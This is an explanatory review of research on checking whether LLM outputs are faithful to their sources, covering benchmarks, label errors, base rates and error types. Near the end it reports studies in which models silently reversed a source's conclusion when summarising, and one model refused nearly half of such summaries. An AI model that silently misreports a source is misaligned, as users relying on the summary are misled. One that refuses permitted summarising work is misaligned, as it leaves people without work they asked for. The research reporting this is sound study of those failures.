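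*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Manveer Singh Tamber and colleagues, compared small checkers with LLM judges on four datasets in 2025. One was AggreFact's newest group. The other three contain text written by LLMs: summaries from RAGTruth, meeting summaries from TofuEval, and FaithBench's summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives each checker's balanced accuracy in judging whole summaries. The two LLM judges, GPT-4o and o3-mini, were prompted to reason step by step.

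| Checker | Parameters | AggreFact, newest group | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval meetings | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck | 355 million | 74.2% | 66.3% | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| TrueTeacher | 11 billion | 77.6% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
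| o3-mini | Undisclosed | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

The checkers have similar scores on AggreFact, where HHEM is only six points behind o3-mini despite having 110 million parameters. Their scores differ more on RAGTruth and TofuEval. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck does about as well on these two datasets as on AggreFact, while the smaller MiniCheck scores 8 points lower on one and 20 points lower on the other. HHEM scores 12 points lower on RAGTruth than on AggreFact, even though its training data included RAGTruth's training portion.

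Size is only part of the explanation, since TrueTeacher is the largest of the small checkers and its accuracy falls the most, by 16 points on RAGTruth and 20 on TofuEval. It was trained on news summaries by pre-LLM summarisers, which are much more like AggreFact than like an LLM's summary of a council meeting. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck was trained on examples written by a 405-billion-parameter model. The datasets also differ in subject and in how people labelled them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a stronger generator. It does show that good results on older summaries are a poor predictor of results on LLM text.

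Every checker did badly on FaithBench. Splitting the summaries into claims helped there, raising HHEM to 66.7%, close to the 68.8% that o3-mini reached with its best prompt. But the same change lowered HHEM's score on the TofuEval meetings from 69.4% to 60.9%. Someone deciding whether to split summaries would need to test both methods on their own labelled text.

### Why FaithBench is so hard

FaithBench contains ten summaries of each of 75 articles from Vectara's leaderboard. It uses articles on whose summaries these detectors disagreed: HHEM, TrueTeacher, *TRUE*'s NLI model, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as judges. This was a sensible use of expert annotators, who aren't needed for obvious errors, but it means that detectors' scores on FaithBench don't represent their average accuracy.

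If four detectors split evenly over whether a summary is faithful, two must be wrong, so the panel's accuracy on that summary is exactly 50%. A benchmark made only of such summaries would give the panel an average of 50% even if its members were right 99% of the time on everything else. FaithBench is less extreme because the detectors disagreed more on some of an article's summaries than on others. MiniCheck was not on the panel, so this effect did not automatically lower its score, but summaries that divide several detectors are likely to be hard for another one.

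The proportion of errors is unusual too. Under the labels that Tamber and colleagues used, 396 of the 750 summaries (53%) contain *unwanted* hallucinations, which are statements that the article contradicts or does not support. Another 84 have only *benign* additions, which are absent from the article but supported by general knowledge, and 67 are questionable. The accuracy figures exclude both groups. MiniCheck, which scores 55.7% on FaithBench, is thus little better than guessing on these difficult summaries, but this does not mean that it misses nearly half of the errors in ordinary output.

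The comparison also involves a commercial interest. Most of its authors have worked at Vectara, which sells access to a more advanced HHEM and to a tool for correcting hallucinations. The comparison does not make the open HHEM look good, so it is easier to trust on that point. But it also introduces Vectara's alternative, FaithJudge, which has by far the best result on FaithBench.

FaithJudge is an LLM judge that assesses a summary after reading the other nine summaries of the same article, along with human annotators' notes on which phrases are wrong and why. With o3-mini as the judge, it rejected 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries (81%) and accepted 176 of the 203 consistent ones (87%). Its balanced accuracy was 84.0%, 15 points higher than o3-mini's without the notes. More notes mainly helped it catch more errors, presumably because generators tend to make mistakes at the same places in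 an article. The method suits a fixed benchmark, where people can annotate each article once and then test many generators on it, but it doesn't help check answers from documents that nobody has annotated.

The difference in accuracy affects how generators rank. Tamber and colleagues ranked the ten models by how many of their FaithBench summaries were labelled as containing any hallucination, then compared that ranking with the automatic ones. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge reversed 6 and the HHEM-based leaderboard reversed 16, while a random order would reverse about 22. The leaderboard's articles are mostly easier than FaithBench's, so its ranking may be better than this comparison suggests, but there is little reason here to rely on small differences between generators.

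### When the label is wrong

All these figures depend on the assumption that the human labels are correct. Seo and colleagues tested that assumption on their 1,749 examples from the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact and three others. Four LLMs judged every example and explained their verdicts. Where a model disagreed with the human label, three further LLM judges examined its explanation, and 344 disagreements remained. Two of the researchers then reviewed each one, which took about four minutes on average.

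The models were at fault in only 68 of the 344 cases. The original label was wrong in 117 (6.7% of all examples), and the right answer was debatable in 159 (9.1%). The reviewers initially agreed on only 52% of cases. Among the ambiguous examples, 38% had a source that was incomplete or only implied the point, 30% had wording that was too vague or had several meanings, 20% depended on outside knowledge, as with the "Red Devils", and 10% depended on numerical precision, such as whether a source that gives 1000.3 supports a claim of 1000.

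Seo and colleagues put the ambiguous examples into a set called GrayFacts and the rest, with corrected labels, into another called ClearFacts. They scored checkers by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. A label's F1 score is high only if the checker finds most examples of that label and is usually right when it assigns it. Before the cleaning, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 73.4, second to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On ClearFacts it scored 81.2 but fell to fifth. OpenAI's large reasoning model o1 overtook it by rising from 72.7 to 85.4, and two versions of open models trained to reason also overtook it.

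Most of the corrections changed a label from unfaithful to faithful. The sample from AggreFact's CNN and Daily Mail summaries began with 47 unfaithful examples and ended with 21, because about 15 were actually faithful and others were ambiguous. Under the original labels, a checker that correctly accepted the faithful ones would have had each counted as a miss.

The new ranking calls for caution because an example reached the reviewers only if a strong LLM had labelled it differently from the annotators. Every correction therefore moved a label towards an LLM's answer, and where all four LLMs made the same mistake as the annotators, the wrong label stayed in ClearFacts. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but similar models probably benefited. The same selection helps explain why o1 scored 9.4 and MiniCheck 30.9 on GrayFacts, both worse than guessing. An example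 could enter GrayFacts only if an LLM's label differed from the original. Another possible reason, according to Seo and colleagues, is that the source datasets treat doubtful cases differently. Either way, MiniCheck ranked high before the cleaning partly because of examples with no clear answer.

Seo and colleagues stress that the combined figure of 16% for wrong and ambiguous labels does not apply to the original benchmarks. They had already discarded about 42% of the examples with a filter for vague statements, and had balanced the sample between faithful and unfaithful examples. People inspected only the 344 disputed cases.

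*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) also has LLMs judge first and people adjudicate. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each give a verdict, a reason and the exact words at fault. This can reveal errors that annotators overlooked. But people who read a fluent explanation before deciding may be inclined to accept it, which would raise agreement with the model without improving the labels.

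### Claims that depend on several facts

Cleaning the labels made it easier to see that small checkers can trail a stronger model. Seo and colleagues split ClearFacts by source and compared MiniCheck with o1, whose prompt included nine worked examples. MiniCheck scored 3.4 points lower than o1 on both the examples from LLM-AggreFact (82.0 against 85.4) and the scientific claims from SciFact (89.8 against 93.2).

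The gap was much wider on claims that require combining facts. On Hover, whose claims draw on several Wikipedia articles, MiniCheck scored 74.9 and o1 scored 85.3. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data, MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model, also beat MiniCheck by 7 points on Hover and 15 on CoverBench. An average over many datasets can therefore make MiniCheck look nearly as good as o1 when most of the claims are simple.

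This matters more as generators improve. When a model only copies and shortens sentences, a checker can match each claim to one passage. A conclusion drawn from a table and two paragraphs is more like the claims in CoverBench, whether or not it is right.

### Annotators who forgive small errors

Labels can also be too lenient. Under the strict definition, a summary is faithful only if every sentence in it is. Zhang, Feng and Zhou asked in *Averaging Bias* (August 2026) whether annotators apply that rule or give a good mark to a summary that is mostly right.

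Five open LLMs judged every sentence in four benchmarks whose human labels cover whole summaries. Each summary was then scored by both the minimum and the mean of its sentence verdicts. If annotators follow the strict rule that one unfaithful sentence makes a summary unfaithful, and the LLMs are reasonably accurate, the minimum should match the human labels more closely. On two of the benchmarks the mean matched better for all five LLMs, and on the other two it did so for three of the five. With the largest LLM on HaluEval, the correlation with the human label was 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum.

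A noisy judge could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm is enough to lower the minimum score. Zhang and colleagues therefore labelled 492 sentences by hand to measure the LLMs' error rates. Under the researchers' statistical model, these rates were too low to explain the pattern. They also reviewed summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five LLMs had flagged the same sentence. Depending on the benchmark, 50% to 89% of the flagged sentences were unfaithful.

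The problem remains when people label single sentences. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test on TofuEval and MSumBench, two datasets in which people had labelled each sentence separately. An LLM broke each sentence into about five small claims, and the same five LLMs judged the claims. The mean again matched the human label better than the minimum did in every comparison. However, false alarms could again have made the minimum less accurate, and this time the researchers did not measure how often the LLMs were wrong, which weakens the evidence.

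The errors that the researchers confirmed by hand are stronger evidence. All five LLMs judged some part to be unsupported in 13.9% of the TofuEval sentences that people had labelled faithful, and in 9.8% of the MSumBench ones. The researchers reviewed ten of these sentences from each dataset and found a real error in four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench. One sentence referred to Resolution 20-0386 where the source had 21-0386. Another said the United States might take military action whatever the outcome of some meetings, when the source said there would first be one more attempt to restore inspections. If these small samples are typical, about 5% of the sentences labelled faithful contain an error.

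Two of the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact come from TofuEval, where a checker is marked wrong for rejecting the sentence with the wrong resolution number and marked right if it misses the error. The finding also suggests another possible explanation for why SummaC did better with the mean than with the minimum. Noise in the scores is one reason to prefer the mean, but if annotators were averaging too, a checker that averaged would agree with them more often without being better at finding errors.

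### What accuracy means when errors are rare

The share of a checker's warnings that are correct depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of answers that are unfaithful. Benchmarks contain many unfaithful examples because researchers need enough of them to measure detection, but a good generator may produce few. So even a perfectly labelled benchmark doesn't show how many warnings will be correct in use.

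Suppose a checker correctly judges 70% of unfaithful answers and 80% of faithful ones. Its balanced accuracy is 75%, slightly above the 73.5% that the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck averaged over the four datasets in the table. If π is the share of answers that are unfaithful, d the share of those that the checker detects, and f the share of faithful answers that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = dπ / [dπ + f(1 − π)].

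Suppose a checker flags 70% of unfaithful answers and 20% of faithful ones. If 200 of a generator's 1,000 answers are unfaithful, the checker flags 140 of those and 160 faithful answers, so just under half of its flags are correct. If a better generator produces only 20 unfaithful answers in 1,000, the same checker flags 14 of those and 196 faithful answers, so a reviewer would have to check an average of 15 flagged answers to find each real error.

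So far, only the number of errors has changed. A stronger generator's remaining errors are probably also harder to spot, since it has stopped making the obvious ones. The lower half of the table shows the results if the checker's detection rate falls to 40% and it still wrongly flags 20% of faithful answers.

| Unfaithful answers per 1,000 | Share detected | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right |
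|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70% | 140 | 160 | 47% |
| 20 | 70% | 14 | 196 | 7% |
| 200 | 40% | 80 | 160 | 33% |
| 20 | 40% | 8 | 196 | 4% |

The assumed drop to 40% is not extreme. It corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 60%, the score that the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck got on FaithBench when the summaries were split into claims.

When errors are rare, the false alarm rate affects the share of correct flags more than the detection rate does. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are unfaithful and a checker detects 70% of them. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 1.4% of the faithful answers. If it detected all 20 but still wrongly flagged 20% of the faithful answers, only 9% of its flags would be right. An operator could reduce false alarms by using a stricter standard for flagging, but the checker would then catch fewer errors.

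Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a detector from Vectara that made this trade. In March 2026 it found only 26.9% of the unfaithful answers in RAGTruth++, a successor to RAGTruth, but every answer it flagged was unfaithful. LettuceDetect, the small model that highlights doubtful words, found 23.3%, and 92.1% of its flags were right. These detectors would rarely give a reader a false warning, but they would miss about three-quarters of the unfaithful answers. A smaller share of their flags would be correct for a generator that made fewer errors.

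The base rate causes a different problem for anyone using a checker to compare generators. In the example, the first generator has ten times as many unfaithful answers as the second, but the checker flags 30% of its answers against 21% for the second. Someone who knows the checker's error rates can correct for this:

π = (share flagged − f) / (d − f).

For the second generator this gives (0.21 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 2%, which is correct. But the correction is sensitive to errors in the assumed rates. If the true false-alarm rate were still 20% but a benchmark had put it at 19%, the estimate would nearly double to 3.9%. If the generator's errors were subtle enough that the checker detected only 40% of them, it would flag 20.4% of the answers. Someone still assuming 70% detection would then estimate the unfaithful share at 0.8%, and the generator would seem more faithful only because its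 errors were harder to detect.

### Scores in late 2025 and 2026

*GauntletScore* (November 2026) reports an average balanced accuracy of 79.5% across the LLM-AggreFact datasets for the checking system it introduces. Its title describes this as matching the best published checkers, based on the public leaderboard on 9 and 15 November. The system's accuracy varied widely across the datasets. It scored 90.6% on REVEAL, which tests steps in chains of reasoning, 87.8% on RAGTruth, and 60.0% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions.

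ExpertQA may be difficult partly because of its labels. When Seo and colleagues examined a sample of 100 examples, they found 14 ambiguous, and the number of clearly unfaithful ones fell from 50 to 29. If the remaining errors on LLM-AggreFact are partly the annotators' mistakes, an average near 80% may be closer to the highest achievable score than it appears. This 2026 result is also not direct evidence about checking the generators of late 2026, because LLM-AggreFact dates from 2024 and most of its LLM output comes from models of GPT-4's generation or earlier.

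Two other leaderboards cover more recent generators, but they score the generators without testing the checker's accuracy. Google DeepMind (2024) created FACTS Grounding, a set of 1,719 tasks in which a model must answer only from a supplied document. Half of the tasks are private so that developers can't train on them. The original version averaged the verdicts of three LLM judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in case one of them favoured its own answers. It used no small checker, which suggests that its designers preferred to pay for large judges when the result mattered. According to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), GPT-5.2 led the version on the Kaggle website on 25 March 2026, with a score of 76.2%.

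Vectara's leaderboard depends on a small checker, HHEM. Vectara relaunched the leaderboard in late 2025 because the leading models' scores on the old set of articles had become too close together. The new set has over 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and about half are technical or complex. At the relaunch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate according to HHEM, at 3.3% of its summaries. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model that had just come out, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%.

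If these figures are accurate, some of the most capable models of the time were less faithful than a cheap one. That is possible, since a model that reasons more may add more of its own conclusions, which the leaderboard's prompt forbids. But the published rate is the share of summaries that HHEM flags, like the 30% and 21% in the example. If HHEM wrongly flags condensed or reworded summaries more often than ones that stay close to the article, a capable model that condenses or rewords more would get a worse rate without making more errors. The rates also rise with the length and complexity of the article, which could be because generators make more mistakes on such articles, because HHEM does, or both. Distinguishing between these explanations would require human labels for a sample of each model's summaries.

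On FaithJudge's own leaderboard, the larger Gemini model does about as well as the smaller one, at least among models from the first half of 2025. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 15.9% for GPT-4o and 16.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. These rates are not estimates for everyday use, because the FaithBench articles are ones that detectors had disagreed on, and Tamber and colleagues left out RAGTruth sources on which none of the original generators had made an error.

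## Which unfaithful statements do checkers miss?

Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can miss different errors. One might overlook altered dates and the other swapped names. The difference matters most when a checker is used to train a generator, because training can make the kinds of error the checker accepts more common. Several research groups have therefore sorted errors by type and tested checkers on each type.

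### Tests that sort errors by type

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) lists error types that later tests have largely kept. It illustrates them with a short text about vaccines. According to that text, the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak, and scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA, then identify possible vaccines, then complete successful trials. The text also describes a COVID-19 vaccine as unlikely in the year it was written, although trials had begun. The examples below are shortened.

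| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | The regulator rejected the Ebola vaccine. |
| Entity | Who or what is involved | The regulator approved the COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | The regulator approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Coreference | What a pronoun refers to | "They" expect no COVID-19 vaccine this year, with no earlier mention of scientists. |
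| Discourse link | The order or cause connecting two statements | Scientists complete the trials, then sequence the DNA. |
| Out of article | The source does not contain the information | China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. |

A seventh type covers sentences too ungrammatical to understand, which current generators rarely write.

Pagnoni and colleagues had people label the errors in 2,250 news summaries by type and compared the labels with automatic scores. FactCC, an early entailment checker trained on artificially corrupted summaries, correlated with human judgement at 0.36 on CNN and Daily Mail articles but only 0.07 on one-sentence BBC summaries. The researchers suggest that FactCC may miss out-of-article errors, which were common in the BBC summaries. But 92% of the BBC summaries contained an error, so there was little variation for any score to track. When the researchers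 removed one group of errors at a time and recalculated the correlation, the results also suggested that FactCC did respond to out-of-article errors. It barely responded to coreference and discourse-link errors, even though its training data included swapped pronouns, and the researchers concluded that training on such simple artificial errors is not enough.

Many FRANK summaries contain several errors, so it is hard to know which one lowered a score. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao et al., 2022) avoids this problem with 889 *minimal pairs*, each made up of a news summary and a copy that annotators changed just enough to introduce one error. In one pair, the edit changes the value of drugs seized on a ship from $105 million to $250 million. The number 250 appears in the article as the weight in kilograms of a different haul.

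Ma and colleagues scored the pairs with 12 automatic measures and evaluated the measures in two ways. *Consistency* is the share of pairs in which the original summary scores higher than the altered one. *ROC AUC* is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so guessing gives 50%. On summaries where annotators were told to introduce a particular type of error, nearly all the measures had an ROC AUC between 50% and 70%. The best, QAFactEval, reached 71.5%, and SummaC reached 55.9%. On a comparable set of errors made by summarisation models, most measures had scored between 70% and 84%.

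BARTScore estimates how likely a summarisation model is to write a given summary. It scored the original summary above the version with an annotator's added error in 92% of pairs, but its ROC AUC was only 60%. The added errors usually lowered the score, but by less than the ordinary differences between summaries. In normal use a checker scores only one version of a text, so ROC AUC is the better guide.

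Errors made from the source's own words were the hardest to detect. All 12 measures were less consistent on them than on errors that introduced new material. The consistency of BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, fell from 76% to 52%. SummaC's fell only from 74% to 70%, so it was doing more than matching words.

Annotators who could choose their own errors often made subtler ones. In one article, thieves entered a vault through an elevator shaft shared by several businesses in the building. When an annotator changed the "communal" shaft in the summary to a "private" one, only four of the 12 measures scored the original summary higher, and SummaC was not one of them. When another annotator, who was asked for a specific type of error, changed the shaft to a staircase, nine measures scored the original higher.

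These results are dated, since the checkers predate MiniCheck and people wrote the errors. *InFi-Check* includes a newer test of 519 examples, in which LLMs inserted errors into longer claims and people verified the results. The model being tested has to name the type of error or recognise that there is none. GPT-4o correctly named 80% of predicate errors and 76% of entity errors, but only 45% of circumstance errors and 3% of discourse-link errors. GPT-5 correctly named 17% of the discourse-link errors.

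These figures are not miss rates, because a model that calls a reversed cause a predicate error has still noticed something wrong. GPT-5 also failed to recognise 59% of the correct claims as correct, so it was hardly too lenient. The paper's own checker correctly labelled 87% of the discourse-link errors, but it had been trained on errors produced by the same procedure. On FRANK's summaries, where the task was only to detect whether there was an error, one version of the checker had a balanced accuracy of 77.2%, barely above GPT-5's 76.5%.

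### Right names, wrong relation

> Source: "Harlow Foods bought Denby Mills after Denby lost its largest customer."
>
> Claim: "Denby Mills lost its largest customer after Harlow Foods bought it."

The source mentions both companies, the purchase and the lost customer. The claim's only error is the order of events, but it might lead a reader to blame Harlow for the loss.

A checker may accept an unfaithful statement that shares most of its words with the source. Two texts with that much overlap usually agree, so a model can reduce its training errors by treating overlap as a sign of entailment. Small checkers seem to depend partly on wording. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found that harmless edits to a summary changed the scores of SummaC and AlignScore too much, and that for some checkers such edits had more effect than correcting a factual error.

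Comparing single sentences causes a related problem with pronouns. On BUMP's coreference errors, SummaC scored the original summary higher in only 47% of pairs, and its ROC AUC was 50.1%, about the same as guessing. SummaC scores each summary sentence alone, so it can't determine whom "he" refers to. In FRANK, DAE tracked coreference and discourse-link errors best. DAE tests whether the source entails each grammatical relation between words in the summary, so this result supports the idea that the other checkers took too little account of how the words were connected.

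### Evidence in more than one place

> Source, page 2: "The city will close four of its ten libraries."
>
> Source, page 9: "In June the council cancelled two of the closures."
>
> Claim: "The city will close four libraries."

As in the conversation about airlines, a checker that keeps only the highest passage score will accept the claim because of page 2's score, regardless of what page 9 adds.

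A model that reads the whole source at once avoids this obstacle but can still combine facts badly. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) describe an article that calls a Japanese spacecraft's mission to learn about the origins of the solar system "groundbreaking". A summary of the article calls the research groundbreaking instead. Large LLM judges missed errors of this kind even when given the full text.

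Gaps in training data explain part of the weakness. To test whether better data would help with the claims on which MiniCheck trailed o1, Seo and colleagues trained two checkers from the same 8-billion-parameter model. They trained the first only on ANLI and the second, ClearCheck, on ANLI plus 25,200 synthetic examples that required several facts. ClearCheck's macro F1 was 81.0 on Hover and 66.0 on CoverBench, compared with 75.6 and 58.5 for the first checker. On the simpler claims from LLM-AggreFact, ClearCheck scored only 0.3 points higher.

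ClearCheck still trailed o1 on both of the harder sets. Macro F1 also reflects both misses and false alarms, so some of ClearCheck's improvement may come from accepting faithful claims it would otherwise have rejected.

### Negation and scope

> Source: "The inspectors did not find lead in every sample."
>
> Claim: "The inspectors did not find lead in any sample."

The source and the claim differ by one short word, but the source is consistent with most of the samples containing lead, while the claim rules out lead in any of them.

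Measures based on shared words barely detect such changes. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) give the example of a summary reporting that Scotland's renewable energy output had "increased" by 45%. Changing the word to "decreased" does not affect the summary's score on ROUGE-L, a common measure of overlap. On news articles, most of the measures they tested were more sensitive to changes to names and other entities than to other errors.

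Gabriel and colleagues did not test entailment checkers, which should do better because NLI training data is full of contradictions. But the BUMP results suggest that these checkers share some of the weakness. When annotators built the error from the source's words, SummaC scored the original higher in 76% of pairs with a changed entity but only 61% with a changed predicate. Neither BUMP nor FRANK reports results separately for negation or words such as "every" and "some", so it is unclear how often checkers miss errors involving them. A direct reversal like "increased" to "decreased" is probably easier to catch than the change from "every" to "any", because reversals are a common form of contradiction in training data, while the effect of changing "every" to "any" depends on what the negation covers.

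### Dropped hedges and wider conclusions

> Source: "In a trial of 84 adults, those who took the drug slept 20 minutes longer on average."
>
> Claim: "The drug helps people sleep longer."

The claim extends a result about 84 adults to people in general. It also presents a past observation as generally true and omits that the effect was small.

Generators often widen findings in this way. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three changes:

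- A statement about a specific group became a *generic*, a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the past tense moved to the present tense.
- A description of a result became a recommendation.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these kinds of conclusion, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's, 46 of DeepSeek's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Most models did worse when told not to introduce any inaccuracies. ChatGPT-4o's count rose to 80 and DeepSeek's to 87, although Claude's fell to 24. The researchers also compared summaries of full medical articles by three GPT-4 and DeepSeek systems with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The LLM summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion.

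These figures count forms of wording, and some of the changes are minor. In one of the paper's examples, a study found that coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats, and a summary reported that it "does not significantly increase" them. Other examples are more serious. A trial found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment for young people with the disease. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current models.

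Peters and Chin-Yee did not run an entailment checker on the summaries, and there seems to be no published test of how well small checkers catch this kind of error. The closest is *InFi-Check*, which includes claims that turn a forecast ("The company forecast growth") into a fact ("The company grew"), but it does not report results for these separately from other predicate errors.

Checkers are likely to miss claims that go slightly further than the evidence. Entailment depends on what a typical reader would infer, and many readers, including the people who label training data, would infer from a successful trial that a drug works. MiniCheck's synthetic data doesn't correct for this, because most of its unsupported claims are missing a sentence of evidence rather than slightly overstating evidence that is present.

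### Numbers and dates

> Source: "The grant covers 12 schools for 18 months."
>
> Claim: "The grant covers 18 schools."

Checkers can miss a wrong number that appears in the source attached to something else. Everything else in the claim matches the source, so a checker that depends on overall similarity has only one token as evidence of the error, and that token has even less influence in a longer claim. People overlook such errors too, like the annotators who accepted a summary with the wrong resolution number, and a checker trained on their labels learns to accept some of them.

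When generators make few obvious mistakes, wrong numbers may be a large share of the errors that remain. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an expert review of statements that an automatic verifier had flagged in answers about heart treatment. Of 59 entries that the experts confirmed as hallucinations, 42% involved a numerical threshold and 24% involved the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only 10% attributed something to a source that did not contain it. The verifier caught all of these errors, so the study shows that such mistakes are common but not how many the verifier missed. Of the verifier's 606 flags, 235 were false alarms.

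In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested how evaluation methods respond as small errors accumulate. They had an LLM produce four increasingly wrong versions of correct answers. In an answer about American independence, for example, the LLM first moved the adoption of the Declaration from 4 July to 5 August 1776, then changed the year to 1781, and finally had the colonies leaving Spanish rule. Methods that split an answer into claims and judged them separately tracked the decline better than LLM judges that rated the whole answer. The study compared answers with a correct answer instead of a source document, but the result fits the idea that one wrong date is easy to miss in a long text.

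### True facts that are not in the source

> Source: "Etna erupted on Tuesday, closing Catania airport."
>
> Claim: "Etna, Europe's tallest active volcano, erupted on Tuesday."

The claim is true, but the source does not mention the volcano's height. Under the strict definition it is unfaithful.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that additions like this were the most common type of error missed by four LLMs: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They asked each model to describe every inconsistency in a set of news summaries, then examined 150 errors that each had missed. In one, the article mentions only "an asteroid", and the summary correctly names it Ryugu.

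The researchers suspected that the models accepted these facts because the facts were part of the models' existing knowledge. To test this on GPT-4o, they first turned each added fact into a question and answer and measured the probability GPT-4o assigned to the answer being correct, which was usually close to 1. Annotators then replaced the true additions with similar false ones, such as another British city in place of London. The source supported the new versions no better than the old, but GPT-4o detected 88.1% of them. GPT-4o had missed all the original errors, so ordinary variation between runs might explain some of the improvement, but hardly most of it. GPT-4o was partly judging whether the claim was true, although its instructions were to compare the claim with the source.

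A checker with a few hundred million parameters stores far fewer facts, so it should be less prone to this error. The larger small checkers, at 7 or 8 billion parameters, store considerably more, so the added size that helps them combine evidence may also make them more likely to use stored facts as evidence. No experiment described here measured this trade-off directly.

Small checkers may also accept an addition because it sounds like the rest of the text. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared NLI scores with human ratings of 51 clinical-trial summaries. The best score correlated at only 0.30 with the overall human rating, and the scores were least related to the rating for unsupported claims. The paper attributes this to claims that are plausible and coherent but have no basis in the source. The evidence is suggestive at most because the sample was so small.

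### Generators that override their sources

The generator's knowledge can also replace what the source says, rather than add to it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied how models summarise documents that conflict with what they learned in training, such as documents that present health misinformation as established fact.

They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words, in the style of an institutional report. Both documents in a pair present a claim as the conclusion of a large study and have the same structure and tone. In one the claim agrees with what models generally treat as true, and in the other it conflicts. The summary should report the conclusion either way. An LLM judge classified each summary, accepting those that reported the claim unchanged or added a clearly separate disclaimer. The main measure is

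FaithGap = faithfulness on agreeing documents − faithfulness on conflicting documents.

All 22 model versions tested, from eight families, had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some versions were successive training stages of the same model. Larger models tended to have larger gaps. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion. On questions of history, morals and politics, where models had no confident view, the gap was close to zero.

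Quite different behaviours can produce a gap. On safety-related documents, one 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 reported the opposite of the document's conclusion 46.9% of the time, without indicating the change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest overall gap but did this only 1.3% of the time on such documents. It refused to write 46.6% of the summaries, which the user can at least see.

Tulu 3's silent reversals appeared mainly during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Before that stage, Tulu 3 was faithful on 90.9% of the safety-related documents and reversed 6.2%, but afterwards it was faithful on 36.3%. To test the role of safety training, Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models with and without the safety data. Leaving the data out raised faithfulness on safety-related documents by 7.5 points after preference training.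 The overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, so safety data is just part of the cause.

The documents' confident wording also seems to have encouraged reversals. The researchers gave seven models 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly for a summary, the models misreported between 37% and 46% of the posts. They weakened a post's claim more often than they reversed it, which happened in only two of 4,592 responses.

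None of the remedies fully worked. An instruction to report the source faithfully raised faithfulness by a median of 8.8 points across 15 models but lowered it for five. The instruction also banned adding opinions, which discouraged Gemma 3 12B from reporting a false claim with a separate disclaimer, as it had often done before. Asking models to reason first widened the gap for some of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 70B, where it rose to 40.7 points. Changing the preference data to favor faithful summaries of conflicting documents was more effective, and cut one model's gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

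### Would the checker notice?

An entailment checker tests only whether the source supports the summary, so it can accept a claim much weaker than the source's. Suppose a source states, "The study confirmed that the supplement prevents infection." A checker that reads only the two texts should catch a summary that says the study found no such effect, because it contradicts the source. To catch a summary that says the study "falsely concluded" this, the checker has to detect one unsupported word. But it will probably accept "The study claims that the supplement prevents infection", which is correct under the definition of entailment because a study that confirmed something also claimed it. Zahraei and colleagues count this last summary as unfaithful because the source expressed more certainty.

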